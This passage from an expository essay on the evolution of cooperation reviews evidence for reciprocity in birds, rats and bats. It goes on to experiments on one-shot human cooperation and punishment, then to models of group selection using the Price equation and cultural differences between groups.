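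He also rejects Clutton-Brock's demand for a net cost at the time of helping. Critics have not accepted energy use or a higher risk of death as sufficient evidence, and a helper whose partner always returns the help will have no lifetime loss to detect. Clutton-Brock's demand is reasonable in that if helping has no cost, a partner has no temptation to stop and there is nothing to enforce. But a short-term cost in energy or danger is enough to create that temptation.

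Carter criticizes the jay experiments for offering none of the cues that would prompt help in nature. A bird that stores food can remember thousands of hiding places for months but might do badly on an artificial memory test. Similarly, an animal may reciprocate by grooming but not by hopping between perches. The criticism is plausible, but a failed experiment with the wrong cues isn't evidence that animals reciprocate in the wild. To get that evidence, biologists need to change how a partner behaves in a natural situation and see whether others respond.

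Indrikis Krams and colleagues tested whether pied flycatchers help neighbors that have helped them. These small birds mob (gather to harass) owls near their nests. The experimenters used three pairs with nest boxes at equal distances. When a model owl threatened the first pair, the third pair came to help, but the second pair couldn't because the experimenters were holding it captive. They then put owls at the second and third pairs' boxes at the same time. The first pair went to help the third pair in 30 of 32 trials. In a follow-up, the second pair needed help, and the third pair came in eight of nine trials while the first pair stayed away.

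When the boxes were only 20 to 24 metres apart, flycatchers always helped their neighbours, even those that had failed to help them. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped before. An owl close by threatens the helper's own nest, so mobbing it benefits the helper directly. This direct benefit is smaller at greater distances. The birds' behaviour therefore fits a mutualistic model when the boxes are close together and a repeated dilemma when they are farther apart.

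In a later experiment, the flycatchers also treated neighbours that seemed unwilling to help differently from those that were unable to. When the experimenters removed a pair but played its alarm calls, so that it seemed present but unwilling to come, its neighbours later helped it in only two of 20 cases. When the pair had been absent and silent, they helped it in 20 of 21. Richard Connor had suggested that flycatchers stay away from unhelpful neighbours to avoid catching parasites. This experiment doesn't rule that out, since a bird that calls but doesn't come might be ill. But the experiments show that past help affects later help, which observation alone could not have established.

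In the laboratory, Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky trained rats to pull a lever that delivered food to another rat. Rats pulled 20 per cent more after receiving help from anonymous partners, which suggests that getting help makes a rat more helpful in general. Help from the same partner increased pulling by a further 51 per cent, so the rats' response also depended on who had helped them, as direct reciprocity requires.

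Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed. In 2013 Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson found that the food a bat had received from another bat predicted its donations to that bat better than relatedness or harassment did. Reciprocity predicts this, but the correlation alone can't show that the earlier help caused the later help, because two bats that stay close for some other reason may also feed each other.

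If reciprocity means any help that depends on returns, the evidence from flycatchers and rats supports Carter's view that other animals have it. His definition even includes plants that cut off resources to root bacteria that provide little in return. Reciprocity is common under this definition, but finding it is weak evidence of which game the partners are playing. The sceptics have a stronger case if they mean lasting cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because few studies have measured all four payoffs, confirmed the dilemma and found that cooperation lasts.

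### Superb starlings over 20 years

Some exchanges may go unnoticed because they take so long. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Alexis Earl, Carter and colleagues analysed 20 years of observations of superb starlings in central Kenya. These birds live in groups of 7 to 60 that include relatives and unrelated immigrants. Several pairs may breed in the same group, and other members help them feed their young and defend their nests. The researchers recorded more than 12,000 visits by 563 helpers to 410 nests across 40 breeding seasons.

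The rate of helping was 76 per cent higher when a helper's relatedness to the breeder was 0.19 than when it was zero. But more than half the help birds gave in their birth group went to non-relatives. Even when relatives and non-relatives had nests on the same day, helpers went to a non-relative's nest about 39 per cent of the time.

Superb starlings often return to helping after they have bred. Biologists had usually assumed that a young bird helps for a while and then becomes a breeder for good, so adults couldn't repay this kind of help. Of 329 starlings with complete life histories, 73 per cent changed roles more than once, so a breeder could later help a bird that had once helped it. The researchers could have observed such an exchange in 528 pairs, and did in 142 of them, or 27 per cent. On average, 272 days passed between the help they saw a bird give and the help they saw it receive.

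Helping rates were 242 per cent higher in reciprocating pairs of birds than in other pairs. Some of these birds were relatives, who might have helped each other anyway, but helping rates were still 169 per cent higher after the researchers controlled for kinship, with a plausible range from about 70 to 330 per cent. Immigrants accounted for most of this effect. Females that stayed in the group where they were born never bred there, so no other bird could repay them by helping at their nests. Among males that stayed, the researchers couldn't separate reciprocity from kinship.

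The researchers needed only three breeding seasons of data to detect the preference for relatives but at least 27 to detect reciprocal helping. A ten-year study, which would cover 20 seasons, would have missed the reciprocal helping. This weakens the argument that reciprocity must be rare because field biologists seldom find it, at least in long-lived animals that have many chances to repay one another. It doesn't show that other species have undetected exchanges of the same kind.

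The starlings may still be helping for other reasons, such as pseudo-reciprocity. Birds in larger groups survive better and raise more young, so a helper may benefit when a breeder's chicks grow up and join the group, even if the breeder never returns the help. But a general benefit from group size wouldn't explain why the starlings clearly preferred some unrelated breeders to others. Help from the particular partner also explained the pattern better than the total help a bird received from its group. Mating opportunities can't be the whole explanation either, because about half the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex.

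A bird may also benefit when one particular companion does well. If two birds each benefit from the other in this way, help would go in both directions. The researchers' measure can't rule this out, because it counted a pair as reciprocating if help had gone both ways at any time during the study. It doesn't show whether a bird gave less after its partner had failed to help. The study also didn't measure what each bird would have gained by withholding help, so it can't show that the starlings were in a prisoner's dilemma.

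In *Reciprocity versus pseudo-reciprocity* (2024), Carter argues that biologists should stop treating these explanations as alternatives and ask how much an animal responds to its partner's help and how much it benefits from the partner's survival or reproduction even without that help. He thinks neither amount is likely to be zero. That seems right for animals that live together for years, but the two explanations still make different predictions about a partner that stops helping but stays healthy and in the group. If others help it only in return for its help, they should help it less, but if they help it only because they benefit from its survival or reproduction, they should continue.

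Recordings might make such a test possible. Researchers played recorded calls to dwarf mongooses to make particular group members seem to spend more time on guard, and the others groomed those members more later the same day. Starlings can recognise one another by voice, so researchers could use recordings to make a bird seem present but unwilling to help. They would have to watch for much longer than a day, because a starling may not have a chance to respond until a later breeding season.

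## Whether one-shot cooperation in people shows altruism

Starlings in the same group may live together for years, so biologists can seldom rule out that a helper will get something back. Experimenters who study people can remove most of the possible returns by pairing anonymous strangers for a single round. A player can't benefit a relative, earn a favour from his partner or improve his reputation. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, he earns less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever his partner does. Many people cooperate anyway, and this is the main experimental evidence that humans are altruistic.

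In the simpler dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between himself and a stranger, who has to accept the division. Christoph Engel pooled the results of many such experiments in 2011 and found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average, though more than a third gave nothing. In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) give the everyday parallel of travellers abroad who tip waiters in restaurants they never plan to visit again.

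Economists often call an act altruistic if it costs the actor money and benefits someone else. The two senses described earlier concern lifetime reproduction and motives instead. Losing ten dollars in a laboratory has no clear effect on how many children a player will have, and he may give up the money without caring about his partner. To interpret one-shot cooperation, we need to know what the players want as well as what they lose, and that depends on which game they are playing.

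### The 2026 global study

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind and reported it in *Science* as *Homo cooperans*. They used the Gallup World Poll, which surveys representative national samples, to ask 101,123 people in 125 countries to make one decision. Worldwide, 69 per cent cooperated, but on average people expected only 47 per cent of their compatriots to do so, according to *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026), a summary from SAFE, the research institute where Peter Andre works.

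*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (2025), in which the same economists analyze about half of these decisions, describes the American version of the game. Each player could take $100 or $70. If both took $70, the researchers would give $400 to a charity that fights global warming.

| | Partner takes $70 | Partner takes $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player takes $70** | $70, and the charity gets $400 | $70 |
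| **Player takes $100** | $100 | $100 |

The global game isn't a prisoner's dilemma if we count only the players' own cash, because two cooperators end up with less than two defectors. *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2017) describes a typical dilemma, in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 20 and the cooperator loses 10. Defecting against a cooperator there gains the defector 10 and costs the partner 20. In the global game, it costs the partner no cash but prevents the donation.

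A player's best choice therefore depends on v, the number of dollars he would give up to bring about the donation. His payoffs are R = 70 + v, S = 70, and T = P = 100. If v is below 30, he should take the $100 whatever his partner does. If v is above 30, R is greater than T and P is greater than S, so the game is a stag hunt for him. No value of v makes it a prisoner's dilemma, because that would require R to lie between T and P, which are equal.

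Someone who values the donation at v dollars, where v is more than 30, should cooperate if he thinks his partner's chance of cooperating is greater than 30/v. If he expects 47 per cent of people to cooperate, the donation must be worth more than about $64 to him, compared with about $43 if he expects the true rate of 69 per cent. On this calculation, pessimism deters only people who value the donation at between $43 and $64. This may help explain why cooperation rose only modestly when the researchers told people that others shared their concern for the common good.

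People who expected others to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves, as we would expect in a stag hunt. This correlation is weak evidence, because cooperators may assume that other people are like them. The researchers also gave information to randomly chosen participants, which is a better test. The information changed their beliefs and made them cooperate more, though perhaps partly by making cooperation seem more like a duty.

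The study is therefore mainly a test of conditional cooperation, but it also involves a sacrifice. A cooperator gives up $30, and almost all the benefit of slower global warming goes to people he will never meet. The replication instructions for *Homo cooperans* (2026) describe measuring altruism by asking people how much of an unexpected $1,600 they would give to a good cause. Those who said they would give more were also more likely to cooperate. So the results are evidence that many people will pay something to help distant strangers if somebody else does too, but not that they will make a sacrifice for their partner or cooperate with someone they expect to defect.

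The expected sacrifice was also tiny. The researchers paid participants in only one country, drawn at random from the 114 where they could offer payment, and carried out the decisions of only a tenth of the participants there. If each country was equally likely to be drawn, a choice had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of being carried out, so cooperating cost less than three cents on average. People in the other 11 countries made a hypothetical choice. Participants answered an interviewer by telephone or in person, so some may have wanted to make a good impression.

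Cooperation ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to about 92 per cent in the most cooperative countries, and exceeded one half in 121 of the 125 countries. Countries with more cooperation in this game also tended to have more in a true prisoner's dilemma that Angelo Romano and colleagues ran in 42 countries. But cooperation in this game accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between countries in the dilemma, so the two games probably measure partly different things.

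### Strong reciprocity and costly punishment

The economists Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles think many people are strong reciprocators, who cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors even when no future gain can make up for what they lose by doing so. The title of Bowles and Gintis (2002), *Homo reciprocans*, is a name for this kind of person, in contrast to the self-interested *Homo economicus* of economics textbooks.

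Much of the evidence comes from public goods games, which are prisoner's dilemmas with several players. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. A student could contribute any part of it to a group project, and each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 of a unit, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. If everyone contributed everything, each would finish with 32 units, compared with 20 if no one contributed. The groups changed after every round, so no two students met twice.

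In six of the 12 rounds, students could see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the person punished. More than 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once, and about three quarters of all punishments went from an above-average contributor to a below-average one. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 units, while in the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or less.

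A student who punished a free-rider could make him contribute more later, but only the free-rider's future partners would gain. Fehr and Gächter call this altruistic punishment, but their evidence suggests that its immediate cause is anger at free-riders. A person can punish out of anger without caring about the free-rider's future partners, so the name fits the economists' sense of altruism better than the psychological one. In earlier work, Fehr and Gächter had found that people punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the cooperators'.

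Krasnow and Delton reply that anger probably evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment, and that people still feel it in a laboratory where they have nothing to gain. They report that people are more willing to punish someone they intend to cooperate with later, or someone they expect to mistreat them or people they value again. This suggests that people usually punish when it could benefit them, but it doesn't explain why they also punish strangers they know they won't meet again.

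Punishing in a group also raises the problem of who should do it, since each member would rather leave it to somebody else. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues simulated groups whose members' willingness to punish varied by degree. Some willingness to punish evolved in groups of up to 25, the largest they tried, without any selection between groups. This required punished members to start cooperating and punishers to stay with them long enough to benefit. Students who changed groups every round could not benefit this way, so the model may explain how the willingness to punish evolved, but not what these students gained by punishing.

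### How a dislike of inequality changes the game

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple theory of why people cooperate and punish at their own expense. A player cares about his own money but dislikes having less than his partner, and dislikes having more, though not as strongly. If he receives x and his partner receives y, the outcome is worth

- x − α(y − x) to him if he is behind, and
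- x − β(x − y) if he is ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β. They also assume that β is less than one, which means nobody would throw money away just to reduce his own lead.

In the tired rowers' dilemma, this leaves R at 3 and P at 2, because both players get the same payoff when they both cooperate or both defect. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 3 more than the cooperator, so T falls from 4 to 4 − 3β and S falls from 1 to 1 − 3α.

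| Player's attitude | R | S | T | P | Game | Confidence needed to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cares only about money | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never cooperates |
| α = 1, β = 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 3.4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never cooperates |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Stag hunt | 83% |
| α = 1, β = 0.5 | 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 2 | Stag hunt | 89% |

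The game becomes a stag hunt when β is above one third, because the player would then rather cooperate with a cooperator than take advantage of him. Two such players can cooperate in a one-shot game if they trust each other.

Players who dislike inequality must be very confident that their partner will cooperate before they cooperate themselves. The player in the last row should defect if he thinks that more than about one partner in nine will defect. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, a player in this dilemma must always be more than two-thirds confident that his partner will cooperate, however strongly he dislikes inequality. A few selfish people can therefore stop others from cooperating, even if most would prefer to cooperate. This could explain why contributions fall in public goods games, because players who start out hopeful meet free-riders and become more pessimistic.

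Concern for a partner's welfare, by contrast, can turn the dilemma into a harmony game, as shown earlier, so that a player should cooperate even with someone he expects to defect. How people respond to others' contributions is therefore a clue to their preferences. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked students how much they would contribute to a public good for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, and nearly a third would give nothing whatever the others gave. A contribution benefits the others by the same amount however much they have given, so someone who cared only about the others' total earnings would have no reason to match their contributions. This result fits a preference for equality or reciprocity better than unconditional concern.

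Dislike of inequality alone can't explain cooperation in the global study. Two players who both defect end up equal, with $100 each, so a player has no reason to accept $70 unless he values the donation.

### Whether people understand the game

All these interpretations assume that players understand how to earn the most. In most public goods games the selfish choice is to give nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. In 2010, Rolf Kümmerli, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and colleagues changed the game so that a player earned the most by contributing everything. Many people still kept something back, even though this was worse for both themselves and the group.

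In a 2013 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West had some people put money into a "black box" that returned an amount to them, without telling them that their contributions benefited anyone else. These people contributed about as much as those who played the ordinary version of the game. When the researchers made the benefits to others clearer, people contributed less, although anyone motivated by those benefits should have contributed at least as much.

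In 2016, working with Claire El Mouden, they had people knowingly play with computers. Players could not have cared about the computers' earnings, yet they divided into the same types as players in ordinary games, including "conditional cooperators" who gave more when the computers gave more. How people played with computers also predicted how they played with other people. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to contribute more, and the usual comprehension questions did not identify all of them. The researchers concluded that we can't assume players' choices in such a game reveal their motives.

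In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had also compared people playing with computers and people playing with each other. They estimated that confusion accounted for about half of the contributions, leaving the other half unexplained. In 2013 Colin Camerer answered Burton-Chellew and West by citing evidence from other experiments, other cultures and brain studies that people help deliberately. Playing with a computer may also be an imperfect test of understanding, because players may treat the computer like a person out of habit. This objection is reasonable for the 2016 experiment but less reasonable for the black box, which gave players no sign that they had partners.

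The evidence from learning is also mixed. In the repeated dilemmas described earlier, cooperation fell with experience when another round was very unlikely. Players may have been learning which choice earned them more, or losing confidence in one another. In 1988 James Andreoni told players at the end of a public goods game that they would play again, and their contributions jumped back up, which would not have happened if they had simply learned to give nothing.

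Confusion is a less likely explanation in simpler games. In a dictator game, the dictator almost certainly understands that he is giving money away. But John List found in 2007 that far fewer dictators gave anything when they could also take money from the other person, so some may give mainly because they think the experiment calls for it. Andre and colleagues reduced the decision to two options after trials in six countries showed that people in some of them had trouble with a game that allowed any contribution. Their figure of 69 per cent is therefore probably less inflated by misunderstanding than most results from public goods games.

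### Generosity when the future is uncertain

If some people understand the game and still give, one explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups where they would meet nearly everyone again, so humans never evolved a way of dealing with one-shot games. Critics call this the "big mistake" hypothesis. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, report two objections to it. Hunter-gatherers probably met strangers, for example when trading or feuding, and people today cooperate less when they know a relationship won't continue.

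*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) avoids both objections. In its model, one-shot games are common and players can partly recognise them, but never with certainty. A player wastes only one favour by mistaking a one-shot game for a repeated one, but may lose a whole partnership by making the opposite mistake.

They simulated populations of 500 individuals over 10,000 generations. In the main examples, half the pairs played a prisoner's dilemma once and half played it repeatedly. Each individual used an unreliable clue to judge which kind of game was more likely. Those who cooperated played tit for tat, and the rest always defected. At the start, individuals almost always defected when they believed a game was one-shot, but an inherited tendency to cooperate despite that belief could mutate and spread.

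With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, individuals who believed a game was one-shot were wrong 16 per cent of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 96 per cent of the games they believed to be one-shot when repeated games lasted ten rounds on average, and in 87 per cent when repeated games lasted five. Clearer clues reduced the chance of being wrong to 7 per cent, but with ten-round games individuals still cooperated in 47 per cent of the games they believed to be one-shot.

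The reason is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that an apparently one-shot game is really a repeated one, p the chance that the partner in a repeated game plays tit for tat, and n the number of rounds. Cooperating costs c now but may make possible n − 1 further rounds of mutual help, so it pays if

qp(n − 1)(b − c) > c.

If q is 0.16 and n is 10, cooperating pays as long as at least 35 per cent of partners play tit for tat.

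The calculation assumes that a player who defects in the first round will never cooperate later. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected in 2011 that real people are more flexible. A hesitant player might defect in the first round and cooperate in every later one. Over ten rounds with a partner who plays tit for tat, he gets 3, then −1, then 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 18. He would have got 20 by cooperating from the start. Hesitating therefore gives him 2 less if the game is repeated and 1 more if it isn't, so cooperating at once is better only if q is above one third. If his partner overlooks the first defection, he gets 21, and hesitating is better whether or not the game is repeated.

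Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that flexible strategies would weaken selection for generosity but said that selection would still favor it. They also argued that hesitant strategies can't represent people, who are often generous on the first move. This second argument is weak because the model is supposed to explain first-move generosity.

In 2014 Matthew Zefferman tested the first argument by adding repentant and forgiving strategies to the simulations. According to Raihani and Bshary, this greatly reduced the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot games, and in some cases selection favoured defection. Zefferman concluded that people probably cooperate in such games because they learn local norms. Delton and Krasnow replied that he had independently replicated their result.

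Zefferman's results are a serious problem for the claim that uncertainty generally favours generosity. Uncertainty can favour it if a first defection usually ends a relationship, but not if people readily forgive. Raihani and Bshary suggest testing how people treat a partner who defects at first and then starts to cooperate.

### Other ways that helping strangers may pay

People may also be unsure whether anyone is watching. A bystander who sees someone refuse to help can later avoid that person or tell others. If a damaged reputation would hurt a person much more than helping would, he may do best to always act as if someone might be watching. Raihani and Bshary note that people give more in public than in private. In some experiments, even a picture of eyes made people more generous, but other researchers, including Raihani and Bshary, failed to reproduce this.

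Doing a stranger a small favour can also show whether he would make a good partner. If he responds well, the two may form a lasting relationship, and if not, the helper has lost little. Because the benefit comes from starting a partnership, the argument works even if a first refusal could later be forgiven. It also predicts that people will do small favours for strangers more readily than large ones. As Raihani and Bshary point out, people hold doors open for strangers but don't usually hand them $100.

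Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, describe experiments on very small favours. A person chooses an apple from, for example, two green ones and one red one. If nobody will choose afterwards, people are about equally likely to take either colour. If somebody else will choose next, around 70 per cent or more take a green apple, which leaves the other person a choice of colours. These results show that people often consider strangers when they give up almost nothing by doing so, but they don't measure how much people would sacrifice.

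Other situations with strangers may not be prisoner's dilemmas. If a public good needs only one or a few contributors, as in a snowdrift game, someone who doesn't know what others will do may reasonably contribute some of the time. Raihani and Bshary suggest that people bring this habit into laboratory games, where every extra contribution brings the same benefit. Strangers can also divide an exchange into small steps, as hamlet fish do with their eggs, and stop if the other side doesn't reciprocate. For example, two traders who meet once can each watch what the other puts down before adding more. In most laboratory dilemmas, by contrast, each player makes one irreversible choice without seeing the other's.

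These arguments explain how a habit of helping strangers could have benefited people in ordinary life. Raihani and Bshary accept that none of these benefits exist in an anonymous one-shot experiment, where a cooperator loses money. They also leave open how often our ancestors met strangers in each kind of situation, so the arguments show only what could have happened.

### Motive and evolutionary cause

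Even if generosity evolved because it benefited generous people, their concern for others need not be self-interested, because people don't have to want what their desires evolved to bring about. Krasnow and Delton use sexual attraction as an example. Men's attraction to women evolved because it led to children, but men are still attracted to women who use contraception. Similarly, an evolved wish to help a stranger doesn't have to include any thought of being repaid.

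A sincere wish to help may even work better than calculating the return. In the simulations of Delton and colleagues, the most successful individuals often cooperated even when they believed they would never meet their partner again. Someone who helped only when expecting a return would have refused in those cases and lost some valuable partnerships. Selection could therefore have favoured people who care about others for their own sake, but the simulations can't show that it did, because they contained only rules of behaviour, not motives.

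Claims about motives and claims about evolution need different tests. Burton-Chellew and West's experiments provide evidence about motives, because someone who gives money to a computer by mistake isn't expressing concern for anybody. Even if every contributor had wanted to help the group, that would not show that generosity had reduced generous people's lifetime reproduction. Showing that would require knowing how generous people fared over their whole lives in the conditions where generosity evolved, which no one-shot game can measure.

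Strong reciprocity is likewise a description of how people behave, and it could have evolved in more than one way. Its supporters and critics could agree that a traveller tips because he wants to be fair to the waiter, but they would still disagree about why such people became common. Fair people may have gained more partners than others did, or groups with many of them may have done better than groups with few.

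## Group selection and competition between groups

Groups with many fair or generous members may outgrow other groups, defeat them, or do so well that others copy them. Biologists call this group selection. But a generous member benefits everyone in the group, including those who give nothing, so selfish members do better than generous ones within every group, even if generous groups do better than selfish ones. Whether generosity spreads depends on which of these two effects is larger, and they can be compared using an equation that George Price developed in the early 1970s.

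### The Price equation

Let p be the share of cooperators in a group, w the average fitness of its members, and Δp the change in p over one generation. If all the groups start at the same size, the overall share of cooperators changes by ΔP, where

w̄ΔP = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures selection between groups, and is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member. E(wΔp) measures selection within groups. It is the average change inside the groups, with more weight on those that grow more.

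In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Everyone has a baseline fitness of 1 and gains 0.5 times the share of cooperators in their group. Cooperators each lose 0.1 in fitness.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
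| Fitness of a defector | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Cooperators a generation later | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

Cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. Selection between groups contributes 0.036 to the equation, and selection within groups contributes −0.016. Dividing the sum, 0.02, by the average fitness of 1.2 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points in cooperators' overall share.

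The result depends on how much the groups differ. Geneticists measure this with F<sub>ST</sub>, the proportion of all the variation in a population that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. In the example it is 0.36. Let b be the total benefit that one cooperator produces (0.5) and c what he loses (0.1). If the benefits simply add up, cooperators increase when

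F<sub>ST</sub> × b > c.

Here the left side is 0.18. If only 5 per cent of the variation lay between the groups, about 61 per cent of one group and 39 per cent of the other would be cooperators. The left side would then be 0.025, and the overall share of cooperators would fall from 50 to 48.4 per cent.

Even a large difference between groups favours cooperation only while the difference lasts. If the two groups kept growing separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators would peak at about 59 per cent after eight generations and then decline. For cooperation to last, something has to keep producing groups that differ, even as migration makes them more alike.

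Chance alone produces some differences between groups, but not enough for altruism to spread. If groups of n people form at random, F<sub>ST</sub> is 1/n, so cooperators increase when b/n is greater than c. But b/n is also the cooperator's own share of the benefit. In a group of four he gets back 0.125 for the 0.1 he gives up, so the act is mutually beneficial. In a group of 100 he gets back only 0.005. The University of Maryland's *Group Selection* summarises a model with a similar result for groups that spread by sending out emigrants. In this model, altruism increases only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds a number of about the same order as the group size, whatever the pattern of migration.

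### Group selection and kin selection

The condition for cooperators to increase looks like Hamilton's rule, with F<sub>ST</sub> in place of relatedness. If people tend to stay where they were born, members of a group share ancestors, which makes them similar to each other and different from members of other groups. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) notes that F<sub>ST</sub> and relatedness are approximately equal when groups are large.

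Biologists once treated kin selection and group selection as rival theories. George Williams argued in 1966 that adaptations for the good of the group do not exist, and group selection fell out of favour. Wilson and Wilson later argued in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology* that biologists should reconsider that rejection. Many now regard kin selection and group selection as equivalent, because either approach can correctly predict how gene frequencies will change. In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, Wilson (2017) quotes Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha's judgement that most researchers in the field seem to accept this equivalence, though some dissent.

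If the two methods give the same answers, biologists can choose the more useful one. West and colleagues argue that kin selection is more useful because its models are easier to work with and to apply to particular cases. In *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans*, West, El Mouden and Gardner argue more broadly that biologists and social scientists who study people have worked too much in isolation, and have therefore misunderstood how natural selection operates and when it can favour cooperation.

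The criticism is a good answer to the claim that group selection is a way around Hamilton's rule, because if the two calculations are equivalent, an act that fails one must also fail the other. But the criticism doesn't show that competition between groups was unimportant. People can also share a norm without sharing ancestors, so we may learn little from family trees about how norms vary between groups.

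### What group competition has to do in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma, competition between groups has to keep making up for what cooperators lose inside them. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, calculate how strong it must be. Let λ be the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. In the donation game, cooperation survives only if

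λ > θc/(b − c),

where θ is larger when fewer groups start out close to full cooperation. Suppose the benefit is 3, the cost is 1, and groups with every share of cooperators are equally common at the start, which makes θ equal to 1. Then λ must be above 0.5. The population's average payoff eventually settles at 2 − 1/λ, which is 1 if λ is 1 and 1.8 if λ is 5. It gets close to 2, the payoff for full cooperation, only as λ becomes extremely large. If a group does best with some defectors, even unlimited competition between groups doesn't bring the population to the best mix.

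Cooperation depends less on competition between groups when the game has several stable outcomes. In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the group does it. A group where everyone hunts stag can take in hare hunters and return to all hunting stag, as long as the newcomers make up less than a quarter of the enlarged group. Selection within groups therefore preserves the difference between stag-hunting and hare-hunting groups. Stag hunting can spread if the better-fed groups occasionally replace the others or attract imitators.

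In 1990, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed group selection among alternative stable strategies. According to the Cultural Evolution Society's summary of this line of work, groups may arrive at different equilibria, and the better equilibria may persist or spread to other groups. Group competition is then a form of equilibrium selection. It can't explain how the first group came to hunt stag, but in a small group that could have happened by chance.

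Handley and Mathew illustrate the same process with two norms about stealing livestock. One population forbids stealing from anyone who follows its norm, and the other forbids only stealing from relatives. The second population has more theft and should gradually decline, as people leave it or adopt their neighbours' customs. But a member of the second population who adopted the first norm alone would be no better off, because he would break the local norm and still lose his animals to thieves. To benefit, he would have to move, or most of his neighbours would have to change with him.

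The condition F<sub>ST</sub> × b > c applies only when benefits are additive. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, show that differences between groups can also hold back beneficial behaviour. In one snowdrift game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0, while a cooperator paired with a defector gets 1 and the defector gets 4. Two groups that are each half cooperators average 2 per person, but if all the cooperators were in one group and all the defectors in the other, the average would be 1.5.

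Competition can also make people cooperate without any selection among groups, because it changes what each person gains. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a public goods experiment in which competition between groups greatly increased contributions. The groups changed every round, so no cooperative group could grow or attract imitators. Instead, competition brought each player's interest closer to his group's. It also raised average earnings, whereas punishment often costs players more than they gain from the extra cooperation. The fact that people cooperate more when their group faces a rival is therefore weak evidence that group selection produced that cooperation.

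### War and differences between groups

Samuel Bowles, one of the economists who proposed strong reciprocity, asked in 2009 whether wars among early hunter-gatherers could have favoured altruism. He combined a model of group competition with archaeological and ethnographic evidence about deaths in conflict. He concluded that if more cooperative groups tended to win, fighting was deadly enough to spread behaviour that benefited the group, even when it considerably disadvantaged the individuals who practised it.

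That conclusion depends on how often groups fought and how much they differed genetically, and researchers dispute both. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg argued in 2013 that much of the killing in mobile hunter-gatherer bands came from personal quarrels rather than war. Handley and Mathew report that critics consider Bowles's estimate of genetic differences inflated. Most other estimates are much lower. Among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest genetic F<sub>ST</sub> was 0.002. At that value, if benefits add up, an altruistic act would have to produce a benefit more than 500 times the altruist's loss for selection to favour it. But ethnic groups are much larger than hunter-gatherer bands, so this doesn't settle how much early bands differed.

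Cultural group selection works on norms and institutions that people learn from each other. Groups can spread these by winning wars, attracting migrants or being copied by other groups. Culture may vary more between groups than genes do, because migrants keep their genes but can adopt the customs of their new home. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries using the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs. They found that the countries differed much more in culture than in genes, and that the cultural differences were large enough to make cultural group selection plausible.

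Handley and Mathew measured such differences among herders in northern Kenya by asking 759 Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana about 49 norms. The table compares their results with other estimates and shows the minimum ratio of benefit to cost at which altruism would spread, if benefits add together.

| Groups compared | F<sub>ST</sub> | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
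| Genes of neighbouring Congolese ethnic groups | Up to 0.002 | 500 or more |
| Norms of clans and territorial sections within Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| Norms of the four Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |
| Attitudes in different countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 |

Cultural differences make group selection much easier, but the benefit must still be several times the cost. These figures are averages over many norms, and the norm that matters for cooperation may vary more or less than the average.

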